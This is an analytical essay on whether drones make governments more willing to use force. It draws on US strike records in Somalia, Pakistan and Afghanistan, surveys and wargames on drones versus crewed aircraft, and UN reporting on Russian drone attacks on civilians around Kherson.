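Crews fired the weapons in the 10 strikes of 2024 and in the 124 of 2025, so the number of strikes can vary widely even when human operators carry them out. For the 2025 total to stay at 10, crews would have had to refuse 114 of the 124 strikes, and nobody else could have carried those out. That is a refusal rate of 92 percent, at which no armed force could function.

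Crews may still have prevented some strikes. Suppose they refused one order in ten in both years. Commanders would then have ordered about 11 strikes in 2024 and about 138 in 2025, and crews would have stopped one in the first year and 14 in the second. The published totals would be the same. The totals also cannot show how many strikes the same leaders would have ordered with weapons that needed no operator.

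### Strikes on boats

Since September 2025 the United States has also attacked small boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific whose crews it accuses of smuggling drugs. Political leaders created this new category of target. In November 2025 the boat strikes were still less frequent than those in Somalia, according to Stars and Stripes, but they have continued. Antiwar.com, the news site for which DeCamp writes, reported a boat strike that killed six people on 1 December 2026.

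The first known attack, on 2 September 2025, consisted of two strikes on the same boat. According to Just Security's article, the people hit by the second strike were probably shipwrecked survivors of the first. The laws of war forbid attacks on shipwrecked people because they are out of the fight. The Department of Defense's manual on those laws lists orders to attack shipwrecked people as an example of "clearly illegal orders", which members of the armed forces must refuse.

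If the survivors were shipwrecked, conditions were close to ideal for an operator to restrain the use of force. The manual described the situation almost exactly, and it required refusal rather than merely permitting it. The second strike went ahead anyway, so if anyone in the chain of command objected, that did not stop it. One incident is weak evidence of how often crews refuse unlawful orders, but in this case a clear written prohibition and the presence of people bound by it were not enough to prevent the strike.

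Critics would object to the boat strikes even if every boat carried drugs, because they believe a government may not kill suspected smugglers it could arrest and try.

### Whether drones added strikes or replaced other force

The counts for Somalia include more than drone strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Doubled Its Airstrikes in Somalia, Surpassing 2024 Levels* reports that both drones and Navy aircraft took part in the 2025 campaign, and AFRICOM's announcements no longer say which aircraft it used. AFRICOM also counts by target, so it recorded the strike of 1 February 2025 as one, although it involved several planes and several bombs. Outside groups may count the same events differently. New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) gives 126 operations in Somalia for 2025 instead of 124. Purkiss (2017) noted that the government reported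 53 strikes outside areas of active hostilities for 2016, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 49 in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. These differences are too small to explain a twelvefold increase, but the mix of aircraft matters for the argument about moral hazard.

If crewed jets carried out much of the increase in strikes in Somalia, the lack of a pilot on board cannot fully explain it. Al-Shabaab has few weapons that can shoot down a jet at high altitude, so a crewed strike there may feel almost as safe to a president as a drone strike. The moral hazard would then come from fighting an enemy who can't hit back, and drones would be only one way to do that.

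A rise in real drone strikes could still mean less force overall if each strike replaced something worse. Oladipo describes air power in Somalia as a low-risk alternative to sending troops, for a White House that wants no long-term presence in Africa and remembers the 1993 "Black Hawk Down" battle in Mogadishu, in which 18 American soldiers died. A ground war against al-Shabaab could kill far more people than 124 air strikes. But Biden's administration carried out only 10 strikes in 2024 without starting a ground war, so the realistic alternative to the 114 additional strikes may have been to do nothing.

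Drone strikes may also have replaced captures. Obama's rules allowed a lethal strike only when capture was not feasible, but some American counterterrorism officials believed that strikes had increased partly because he closed the CIA's secret prisons, which left the government with fewer places to hold prisoners. On their account, the total number of people the government tried to capture or kill changed less than the number it killed.

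Pakistan is the country where drones are most likely to have increased the number of strikes. The United States was not openly at war there, Pakistani leaders objected in public, and the target areas were remote and mountainous. It is hard to imagine the United States sending jets or commandos across the border 122 times in one year. This is a judgment about what would have happened without drones, and testing it properly would require giving decision-makers the same crisis twice, once with a drone available and once with only a crewed aircraft.

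## Surveys and wargames on the decision to use force

Several researchers have given similar groups of people the same crisis scenario and changed only the type of aircraft. Most of the participants were members of the public, and some were military officers. Changing the aircraft changes the danger to the attacker's own people, which is the danger that matters in the moral hazard argument. It doesn't change the degree of human control, because the drones in these scenarios are remotely piloted.

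### Drones, jets and paratroopers

Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of such experiments on Americans. In one, a representative sample of 1,000 US adults read a mock news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Some respondents read that drones would carry out the attack with no risk to American personnel. Others read that the attack would be carried out by crewed aircraft, which the militants probably had no weapons to hit, or by paratroopers. Everyone then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke repeated the experiment with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whose users tend to be younger and better educated than other Americans.

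Support for drones did not differ significantly from support for crewed aircraft in either group. The paratroopers got less support than drones. The odds that a respondent gave the plan the highest rating were 28 percent lower for paratroopers in the representative group and at least 35 percent lower in the online group. This is a modest effect. If 40 percent of people gave a drone strike the highest rating, 28 percent lower odds would mean that about 32 percent gave the paratroopers that rating.

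Respondents expected more American casualties from the ground assault, but they thought all three attacks equally likely to succeed and equally dangerous to civilians. So they seem to have preferred drones because drones protect Americans, not because they thought drones were more precise. The news stories had strongly implied that the air attacks were safe for American forces, which could have produced this result. But Walsh and Schulzke found the same pattern in another experiment that didn't mention the risk to American forces. Respondents in that experiment saw pairs of attack plans and chose one from each pair. The plans differed at random in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, international support and risk to civilians. Replacing ground troops with drones raised support by about as much as changing the mission from restraining a hostile state to fighting terrorists. A high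 risk of civilian casualties had a larger effect than the choice of weapon.

The small gap between drones and jets suggests that the American public regards any air attack on a weak enemy as safe. This fits the campaign in Somalia, where the United States has used both. Drones therefore probably add little public support where jets could do the job, but they may add more where the alternative is a ground raid. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke found that drones were more popular than ground troops for several kinds of mission, including humanitarian intervention. The advantage tended to be smallest for counterterrorism, where people were more willing to accept casualties. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that drones could, at the margin, help leaders fight more wars, and more types of war.

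### When there is another way

The moral hazard argument is mainly about force that a government doesn't need to use. Surveys often miss this because they offer only military options. Aaron Hoffman and his colleagues, whose method Walsh and Schulzke borrowed, found that people tend to assume force is a last resort unless told otherwise, and that support falls when they learn an alternative might work. Walsh and Schulzke reasoned that if drones create a moral hazard, support for drone strikes should not fall in this way, because a strike that risks no American lives would appeal to people whether or not it was necessary.

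They tested this on 1,147 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the scenario, Iraqi troops were defending an important bridge against militants, and the United States planned to help the Iraqi troops with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half of the respondents read that the secretary of defense had found the decision easy because the alternatives to American intervention were unlikely to work. The other half read that he had found it difficult because the alternatives were likely to work.

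Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack. The odds of stronger support fell by about 49 percent for drones, 37 percent for crewed aircraft and 55 percent for ground troops, based on the coefficients that Walsh and Schulzke report. If the moral hazard argument is right, the drop should be smallest for drones. It was smallest for crewed aircraft, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics have overstated the danger, at least as far as the American public is concerned.

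The experiment is good evidence against an extreme version of moral hazard, in which people stop caring whether a strike is necessary once it is safe for their own side. It is weaker evidence against a milder version. Only about 190 people read each of the six stories, so drones could have weakened the effect of good alternatives by a fair amount without the analysis detecting it. The alternatives in the story, dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops, also meant fighting for the bridge, so respondents who preferred them were only choosing who should fight. Critics of drones worry more about countries where the United States isn't already fighting and could negotiate, make arrests or do nothing.

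### Sending a drone and shooting one down

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts and the general public using three scenarios, described in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017). Respondents decided whether to send an aircraft into a contested area, whether to shoot down another country's aircraft there, and how to react if someone shot down their own. For half of them the aircraft was a drone, and for the other half it had a crew. According to *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a trade press report from AFCEA, almost 70 percent were willing to send a drone into contested territory, and whether the aircraft was a drone or crewed significantly affected decisions to start or escalate a conflict.

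This seems to conflict with Walsh and Schulzke's finding that people barely distinguish drones from jets, but al-Qaeda in Yemen, the target in their scenario, had no means of shooting down a jet. A rival state in a contested area may well have them. The crew's safety matters more to the decision when the crew is in real danger. If so, drones will make more difference in confrontations between states than in campaigns against armed groups, where the United States has mostly used them.

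A separate survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, published by CNAS (2016), gave respondents seven scenarios. In each, they could choose an unmanned air strike, a manned one, either, or no strike, and could explain their reasons. This design is better for studying restraint than asking only which aircraft to use, because a person can prefer drones to jets and still think that neither should attack.

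Drones are also more likely to be attacked than crewed aircraft. Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg asked military officers how they would respond to an intruding aircraft. They were five times more likely to say they would shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening Su-25, a crewed attack jet, according to Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Similarly, NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft only intercepted them. Violent incidents may therefore become more common, because governments send drones where they wouldn't send crews and their rivals feel freer to fire on them.

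### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Survey respondents answer alone and quickly, whereas governments decide in groups, after argument. Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame to capture some of that group process. In an ordinary wargame, officials or officers play through a crisis once, so nobody knows which feature of the crisis produced their decisions. Lin-Greenberg instead ran several nearly identical games and changed one feature (*Game of Drones*, 2019).

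He recruited 28 people with military experience for games at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in the autumn of 2017, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Every team played the same planning cell in an American air operations centre. The crisis involved two invented states in Central Asia. Dakastan, an American ally that hosted a US airbase, was disputing a resource-rich border region with its neighbour Katunia. Katunian-backed forces had been attacking Dakastan, and the United States was providing air defence and intelligence.

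A Katunian missile then shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and most of the wreckage fell on territory Katunia controlled. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four Americans on board had died. Each team had to plan a response. The Katunians followed a fixed script, so no opposing team reacted to the plans. Research assistants took notes on how the players reached their decisions.

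None of the four teams that lost a drone planned a military strike or tried to recover the wreckage. They proposed diplomatic protests, armed escorts for later flights or a higher state of alert. One player called the drone "a mostly disposable asset", and another joked about where to bury the survivors. All three teams that lost a crew planned air strikes on Katunian military targets such as airbases and missile sites, and most also sent troops into Katunian territory to bring back the bodies. These players spoke more angrily, and some argued that the deaths of Americans required a response that would deter further attacks.

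Lin-Greenberg considers seven teams too few for statistical analysis. But all three teams in the crewed games chose to strike and none of the other four did, so luck seems an unlikely explanation. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games only once in 35 times. The larger uncertainty is whether 28 people at two sites resemble those who would make the decision in a real crisis.

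The games also can't separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of the deaths, because the teams that lost a crewed aircraft lost four people with it. The players might have reacted more mildly if the crew had bailed out safely. A case from Israel suggests that deaths aren't the whole explanation. Alnajar notes that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in February 2018 after losing an F-16 whose pilot survived.

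In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used a survey experiment to check the result. A survey can reach many more people than seven teams, though they answer without the discussion that a wargame allows. The book reports seven survey experiments, including one with 1,609 people from Mechanical Turk. His doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), tested both parts of his theory on military officers as well as the public: whether drones make people more willing to start an operation, and whether losing a drone makes them less likely to retaliate.

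### More frequent, but milder

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg predicts more frequent but milder conflicts. He bases this on the wargames and surveys, and on case studies of American reconnaissance flights in the Cold War and Israel's operations against its neighbours. He describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder" (quoted in Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). A government that once had to choose between a protest and a crewed mission can now send or shoot down a drone.

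Lin-Greenberg illustrates this with the American pilot Gary Powers, whom the Soviet Union shot down and captured in 1960. The capture wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He thinks the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone, because there would have been no prisoner and both governments would have preferred to keep quiet. He does not claim that drones prevent war. He also warns of moral hazard and calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

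Alnajar admires Lin-Greenberg's methods but objects that he never says whether more frequent but less escalatory uses of force add up to more or less violence overall. Lin-Greenberg's policy advice concerns whole conflicts, but his evidence covers only individual incidents. For instance, he concedes that drones narrow the range of settlements that rivals could reach without fighting, but does not list this among his caveats when he suggests, three pages later, reconsidering restrictions on drone exports. His systematic case studies also stop in May 2022, so they leave out Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones as part of a very large war.

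An invented example shows why total deaths matter. Suppose a government flies 10 crewed missions a year against a rival. Each mission kills one person, and one in ten leads to a retaliation that kills 100. The expected toll is 110 deaths a year, 100 of them from retaliation. With drones, the government flies 40 missions, and only one in 50 leads to retaliation. Expected deaths from retaliation fall to 80, but the missions themselves kill 40 people, so the total rises to 120, even though expected deaths per mission fall from 11 to 3. With 30 drone missions, the total would be 90, which is 20 fewer than with crewed missions.

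The wargames provide evidence about only one of these numbers, the chance that a lost aircraft leads to retaliation. They don't show how many more missions a government will fly or how many people each mission will kill. The answer probably also depends on the enemy. Between two states with air defences, retaliation could kill thousands, so a small reduction in its likelihood could outweigh many additional incidents. An armed group such as al-Shabaab seldom shoots down American aircraft, so the United States has few losses to avenge. Drones can therefore make strikes on such a group more frequent without preventing much escalation.

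### From a scenario to a president

An experiment of this kind can show that the type of aircraft changes people's choices when everything else stays the same, which a strike count cannot show. But a small change in opinion in a survey may disappear under the pressures on a real leader, or grow if the leader faces the same choice every week.

Historical cases point in the same direction as Lin-Greenberg's result. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombarded rebels Turkey supported in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones it lost over communist countries.

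The size of the effect in the wargames is harder to accept. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, the United States usually responded to the loss of a crewed aircraft in the Cold War with a strongly worded diplomatic message. It mobilized a large force after North Korea destroyed a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969, but he treats this as one of the more drastic cases. In his wargames, all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft planned air strikes. The players were acting as military planners, whose job is to produce military options, and they didn't have to live with the consequences. A president facing the Soviet Union or China had good reasons to stop at a protest. The games may therefore exaggerate how violently governments respond to the loss of a crew, and so how much violence drones prevent.

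Another difference between wargames and real incidents is that a government can sometimes deny losing a drone. Russia could do so because Turkey had no captured or dead pilot to display. Players in a wargame know the aircraft was theirs and can't deny the loss. Some of the restraint governments show after losing a drone may come from being able to deny the loss, rather than from caring less about it.

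There is little direct evidence about presidents. Macdonald and Schneider's *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017) uses the language of Presidents Bush and Obama to estimate how willing each was to take risks during the war in Afghanistan. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published in Political Violence at a Glance, they conclude that Obama's aversion to risk led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft and other conventional forces. They count about 50 unmanned strikes under Bush and more than 500 under Obama. The difference fits the idea that drones appeal most to leaders who fear losses. But the comparison covers only two presidents, and Obama inherited better technology and soon had more drones, so his temperament can explain only part of the increase.

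Leaders may also misjudge the public. Walsh and Schulzke cite research by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who found a widespread belief among policymakers that Americans will not tolerate military deaths. Many officials drew that conclusion from the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, although the scholar James Burk found that support for the mission had dropped before the battle. The public's tolerance for deaths depends heavily on whether people expect to win. A president who underestimates that tolerance could order more strikes once drones are available, even if voters would have accepted crewed missions. Walsh and Schulzke's surveys of the public could not detect this kind of moral hazard, because it would depend only on what leaders believe.

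### Whether the public would restrain leaders

Voters could restrain drone use by punishing leaders for careless or unnecessary strikes. Walsh and Schulzke found some evidence for this. People who were led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families if a strike killed civilians anyway. Support also fell when a planned attack put civilians at risk unnecessarily, even if the target group directly threatened the United States. It fell further when respondents learned that the attack would violate international law. Promising precision can therefore lead people to judge strikes by a higher standard. But this can restrain a government only if people learn that civilians died and that the government could have avoided those deaths. Experimenters tell respondents both facts, whereas voters depend on the government, journalists and outside investigators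 for them.

Public judgment also depends on how a government presents its strikes. Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* used a survey experiment in March 2021 to examine whether two features shape that judgment. The first was whether a country used drones tactically, such as to support troops in a declared war zone, or strategically, such as to kill terrorist leaders elsewhere in planned strikes. The second was whether the country alone set the limits meant to protect civilians or accepted limits shared with other countries. Respondents combined the two when judging a strike's legitimacy. Shared limits made strikes seem more legitimate, and for tactical strikes they could lead respondents to see the country as free of any moral blame for civilian deaths.

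Lushenko notes that the appearance of external control may be enough to produce this effect. If so, oversight could weaken the public's restraint on a government while doing little to protect civilians. For example, if a government let allies review its strikes but gave them too little information to object to any, the public might forgive mistakes it would otherwise have condemned.

A promise to keep an operator in the loop could work in the same way. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted on its own in the third. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully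 autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries.

Opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for that last use. Across all six uses, people who thought AI was generally beneficial were the most supportive, followed by those with hawkish foreign policy views. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it against rivals. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive".

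Public opinion could therefore discourage a government from openly using weapons that kill without human approval. It is much less likely to limit how many strikes operators approve, or to ensure that they have time to examine each target. A government could satisfy many of the doubters by adding an operator, even one with only nominal control.

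## Records of who is killed by piloted drones

Unlike surveys and wargames, casualty records show whom armed forces actually killed. Three campaigns have left enough evidence to examine: American drone strikes in Pakistan, American air attacks in Afghanistan, and Russian drone attacks around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. In all three, a person watched the target on a screen and released the drone's weapon, yet the danger to civilians varied greatly both between and within campaigns.

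### Pakistan before and after the near-certainty standard

After President Obama announced the near-certainty standard in a speech in May 2013, recorded civilian deaths in Pakistan almost stopped. Using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Bennett-Jones (2015) counted between 416 and 953 civilians killed in the 371 strikes before the speech, and between 0 and 6 killed in the 42 strikes from then until early February 2015. The rate fell from between 1.1 and 2.6 civilian deaths per strike to at most one for every seven strikes.

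This kind of comparison can't show why deaths fell. If drones and intelligence had been improving steadily for years, deaths would have fallen whatever the rule. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to get round this problem with regression discontinuity. Suppose a school gives free tutoring to every pupil who scores below 50 on a test. Pupils who scored 49 and 51 are otherwise much alike, so if those who scored 49 do noticeably better the next year, the tutoring is probably the reason. Raman and colleagues used the start of the near-certainty standard as the threshold and compared the months just before and after it. Steady improvement would reduce deaths gradually, so a sudden drop at the threshold would suggest that something changed at that moment.

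The researchers couldn't use the date of the speech, because officials had been applying the standard before Obama announced it. They interviewed people who had worked on the policy, including Luke Hartig, one of its main authors at the National Security Council, and concluded that the standard took effect 18 to 30 months before the speech, between about November 2010 and November 2011. They then looked for the sharpest change in the casualty trend and found it in July 2011, with a margin of error from May to August. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, they use this earlier date to answer Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer who thinks Obama's limits had an effect "only at the margins". If practice changed in 2011, strikes were already fairly safe for civilians in the months just before the speech, so comparing casualties before and after the speech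 misses much of the improvement.

Raman and colleagues took the midpoint between the Bureau's lowest and highest estimates of civilian deaths for every month with a strike. They drew one straight line through the months before July 2011 and another through the months after, giving the most weight to the months closest to that date. They measured the gap between the two lines at July 2011. The gap was 12.6 civilian deaths a month when they used 22 months on each side, and 8.5 when they used 48.

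The data are too few and too uneven to make either estimate firm. In the researchers' most cautious test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 12.6 about 7 times in 100 if nothing had really changed at the threshold. For the wider window, the figure is about 14 times in 100. Researchers usually dismiss chance as an explanation only when the figure is below 5 in 100, and only less cautious versions of the test meet that standard.

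The choice of July 2011 adds to the doubt. Anyone who searches an uneven series for its sharpest break and measures the gap there will tend to find a large one, even if the series is only fluctuating. The interviews make the date more credible, but they point to a period of about a year rather than to July.

Totals from the same study suggest that strikes became safer in at least two stages:

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths (midpoint) | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilians as a share of all deaths |
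|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 27% |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 12% |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 2% |

These strikes total 430. *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes*, which the three researchers wrote for Brookings, gives the same total, although their paper puts it at 351 in one place. Civilian deaths per strike fell by about two-thirds after July 2011 and by a further 85 percent after the speech. One sudden change in 2011 can't account for the second fall. Officials may have tightened their practice in stages, which would fit the interviews, or something other than the rule may have kept improving.

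Strikes also fell from an average of 5.2 to 3.2 a month, counting only months with strikes. If each strike had still killed 2.3 civilians, monthly civilian deaths would have fallen from 11.9 to about 7.3. They fell to 1.7, so most of the improvement came from fewer civilian deaths per strike. Raman and colleagues found no sudden change at the threshold in the number of strikes or in the number of combatants killed. This fits the filter model, in which better checking removes wrong targets and may leave the number of strikes much the same. The standard probably prevented some strikes as well. In the Brookings article, the researchers mention a policy analyst who complained that it had led to "missed opportunities" to hit terrorists.

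Raman and colleagues found no significant break in civilian deaths per strike at the threshold, although the averages before and after it differed significantly. Monthly deaths can only drop suddenly if strikes become rarer or less deadly, so either the data were too noisy for these other tests to detect a real change, or part of the monthly gap is due to chance. Their estimate that the standard saved about 320 civilians also assumes that, without it, the later strikes would have been as deadly as Obama's earlier ones.

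### Other reasons for the fall in deaths

Bennett-Jones describes several developments that could have protected civilians whatever rule governed the strikes. Drones could stay in the air longer, their missiles carried smaller charges, and the United States had spent huge sums learning about militant groups along the border. Pakistani politics also affected the number of strikes. In late 2013 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif complained that the strikes had ruined his attempt to talk to the Taliban, and the United States suspended the strikes for several months.

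Raman and colleagues acknowledge that by 2011 the United States had already killed the most threatening militants it was hunting. The remaining targets may have been less urgent, making it easier to wait for a clear shot. On technology, the researchers argue that the rule in force determines how much risk civilians face, however capable the drone is. That argument is persuasive for better cameras, which a hurried crew can ignore, but less so for smaller missiles, which kill fewer bystanders however careful the crew is. A political shock is another possible explanation, because American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, the first month within the researchers' margin of error.

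A better test would be a comparison with a second country that had similar drones but no such rule. Raman and colleagues considered Afghanistan, which the administration exempted as a war zone, but they lacked the data. A rough comparison favours the rule. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* notes that in 2013 civilian deaths from drone strikes were close to zero in Pakistan but reportedly rose by 300 percent in Afghanistan. Better aircraft wouldn't explain the difference, since they should have helped in both countries. Nor would different pilots if, as Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* points out, the US Air Force also supplied the pilots for the covert missions over Pakistan. The comparison is only suggestive, though, since deaths in Afghanistan could have risen simply because drones carried out more strikes there.

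The near-certainty standard also applied in Yemen, but Bennett-Jones found no fall in civilian deaths there like the one in Pakistan. At least 54 strikes before the speech killed between 49 and 56 civilians, and 23 strikes after it killed between 7 and 24. Civilian deaths per strike fell by two-thirds by the lowest estimates, but didn't fall at all by the highest. Bennett-Jones suggests that the United States had poorer intelligence in Yemen, and that military special operations forces, which had more control of the drones there, may have applied the standard less strictly than the CIA did in Pakistan. A presidential rule therefore seems to protect many people only when intelligence is good and the agency carrying out the strikes takes the rule seriously.

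All of these figures depend on who counts as a civilian. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, argued in 2014 that American officials were probably underestimating civilian deaths in Pakistan, partly because it is hard to tell from the air who has died. He counted people of unknown status as civilians, since the laws of war require attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. By his count, about 8 percent of the strikes since 2011 had harmed civilians, though the number fell sharply in 2013. Just Security objects that this presumption is sensible before an attack but a poor way to estimate deaths afterwards, because some of the unidentified dead were almost certainly fighters. A record with no confirmed deaths can also be wrong. In January 2015, shortly before Bennett-Jones published his figures, the CIA unwittingly killed two hostages in a strike in Pakistan.

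### Who made the strikes safer

The near-certainty standard is the best evidence so far that people can make drone strikes much less dangerous to civilians. People other than the drones' operators seem to have been mostly responsible. Raman and colleagues write that analysts, an intelligence officer and the drone's operator all contribute to the intelligence behind a strike, and that the operator's contribution carries the least weight. They believe the standard led to closer scrutiny of the intelligence officer's assessment, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal advice. They write that operators protest only when a strike is plainly illegal, and usually after it has happened.

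The researchers did not measure these weights, so the operator may matter more than they suppose. Meeting the standard of near certainty that no bystander is present requires someone to watch the place until the missile lands. The operator provides the pictures for this and can call off the strike if a child walks into view. The standard may have worked partly by giving crews a reason and permission to use the time that drones had always allowed them. Even if it did, the improvement came from a change in what superiors demanded of operators who were already there.

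### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Lewis used classified military data from 2010 and 2011 to compare attacks by drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, and found that a drone attack was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties. If watching targets for a long time through a good camera protected civilians, drones should have harmed fewer of them per attack.

Lewis also found that drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of civilian casualties "per incident". The Pentagon did not clarify the terms when asked, but Lewis told Geographical Imaginations, a blog on war and geography, that an engagement is any use of force against a target and an incident is an engagement that harmed civilians. The two findings are therefore compatible, since the first is about how often attacks harmed civilians and the second is about how many people were hurt when they did.

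Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose crewed aircraft attack 2,000 times and harm civilians in 20 of those attacks, while drones attack 100 times and harm civilians in 10. Each of these incidents causes three casualties, so the casualties per incident are identical. But 1 percent of the crewed attacks harm civilians and 10 percent of the drone attacks do, which is the tenfold difference. Crewed aircraft still cause more casualties in total, 60 against 30, because they attack more often. Lewis makes the same point about the real figures, noting that his ratio does not mean that drones harmed more Afghans than jets and helicopters did.

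Bad attacks by drones were about as harmful as those by crewed aircraft but much more common, which fits mistakes about who the target was. If the drones had used weapons too large for their targets, each bad attack would probably have hurt more people. In one of Lewis's examples, American forces mistook men digging drainage ditches for militants burying a bomb. A better picture of the digging doesn't prevent this mistake, because the men look much the same in either case.

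Training can prevent such mistakes if it teaches crews what ordinary rural work looks like from above and which alternatives to rule out before firing. CNA attributes the higher risk from drones to a failure to recognize and deal with factors other than the aircraft, including planning and training. On this view, drone crews had more time to look, but nobody had made sure that they would use it well. The Afghan result therefore counts against the prediction that crews with time to watch will make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't show whether well-trained crews would.

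Lewis has also described how slowly the US military learned from its mistakes. Between 2006 and 2009, commanders in Afghanistan investigated each incident, changed their guidance and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but similar incidents continued. He credits a later study, which General David Petraeus requested, with ending this pattern. Its researchers were independent of the forces involved and found recurring problems by looking at several years of incidents together. A drone crew can't do this because it sees only its own missions, and a mistake that happens once in ten attacks may look like bad luck to the crew.

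The tenfold ratio may not hold elsewhere. Lewis limits it to one country and one period, although he expected the risks he had identified to persist unless someone dealt with them. Jets and drones may also have flown different missions. If jets mostly bombed positions from which fighters were shooting at troops, and drones mostly followed suspects through villages, drones would have had the worse record even with equally good crews. Only an executive summary of the study is public, so outsiders can't check how far Lewis allowed for this.

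Some attacks are also hard to classify as drone or crewed because both kinds of aircraft take part. In February 2010 a drone crew followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, and helicopters then attacked them, killing between 15 and 21 civilians. A count that classifies attacks by which aircraft fired would record this one as crewed, although drone surveillance helped lead to it.

CNA also found that drone strikes in Pakistan were, on average, more likely to harm civilians than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. The two campaigns faced different enemies in different terrain, and CNA warns that the figures need further study. But if drones in Afghanistan were ten times as dangerous to civilians per attack as crewed aircraft, and strikes in Pakistan were more dangerous still, then the record in Pakistan was very poor before the near-certainty standard applied. Some of the later improvement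 there may have come from correcting faults that other forces had already learned to avoid.

### Russian operators around Kherson

Mistakes explain much of the civilian harm in Afghanistan, but not the Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson. Ukrainian forces retook the city in November 2022, and the Russians withdrew across the Dnipro river. In July 2024 Russian operators on the far bank began systematically attacking civilians on the Ukrainian side. The most detailed early account is the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). The Commission, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks, and worked out the location of 124 of them.

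Most of the drones were commercial models that soldiers had adapted to drop explosives, and a few exploded on impact. A camera let the operator follow a person in real time and choose when to attack. Most attacks took place in daylight. The Commission found that the places it investigated had no soldiers or military equipment at the time of the attacks.

Some operators tracked their targets and waited before attacking. In January 2025 a drone followed a 33-year-old man along a street in Kherson, stopped above the tree where he was hiding, and dropped an explosive that badly wounded his leg. Operators following cars sometimes waited until the driver stopped and the passengers were opening the doors, which probably made the blast more lethal. Others attacked ambulances while the crews were treating the wounded.

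Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published the footage, often set to music and edited to look like a video game. One channel, with more than 50,000 followers, posted such material nearly every day. Some posts marked a "red zone" and called any vehicle inside it a legitimate target. A July 2024 post warned civilians that "any movement is a target" in this zone.

Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. In October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River, in three provinces. Local authorities there put the toll since July 2024 at over 200 dead and 2,000 injured. Operators also used several drones in turn to attack a home. One drone broke a hole in the roof and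 a second dropped an explosive through it, while others hovered above to stop people from putting out the fire.

These small explosives injure about ten people for each person they kill, so a count of deaths alone, like the one for Pakistan, would leave out most of the casualties, as well as the thousands of people who left their homes. The Commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. In September 2026 the Commission's chair, Erik Møse, reported that civilian casualties from drones near the front had risen further, according to Pitsuriak and Kovalenko's (2026) article *UN* on the Ukrainian news site Babel.

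Russia does not recognize the Commission. It had left 35 written requests unanswered by October 2025, and in September 2026 Møse said it had ignored 41 appeals. Russian officials have accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in Russian-occupied territory. The Commission tried to investigate but reached no conclusion, because Russia gave it no access and the former residents it could safely interview had not seen such attacks themselves. The evidence against the Russian operators is strong because much of it comes from their own cameras, but it doesn't show whether Ukrainian operators behave better.

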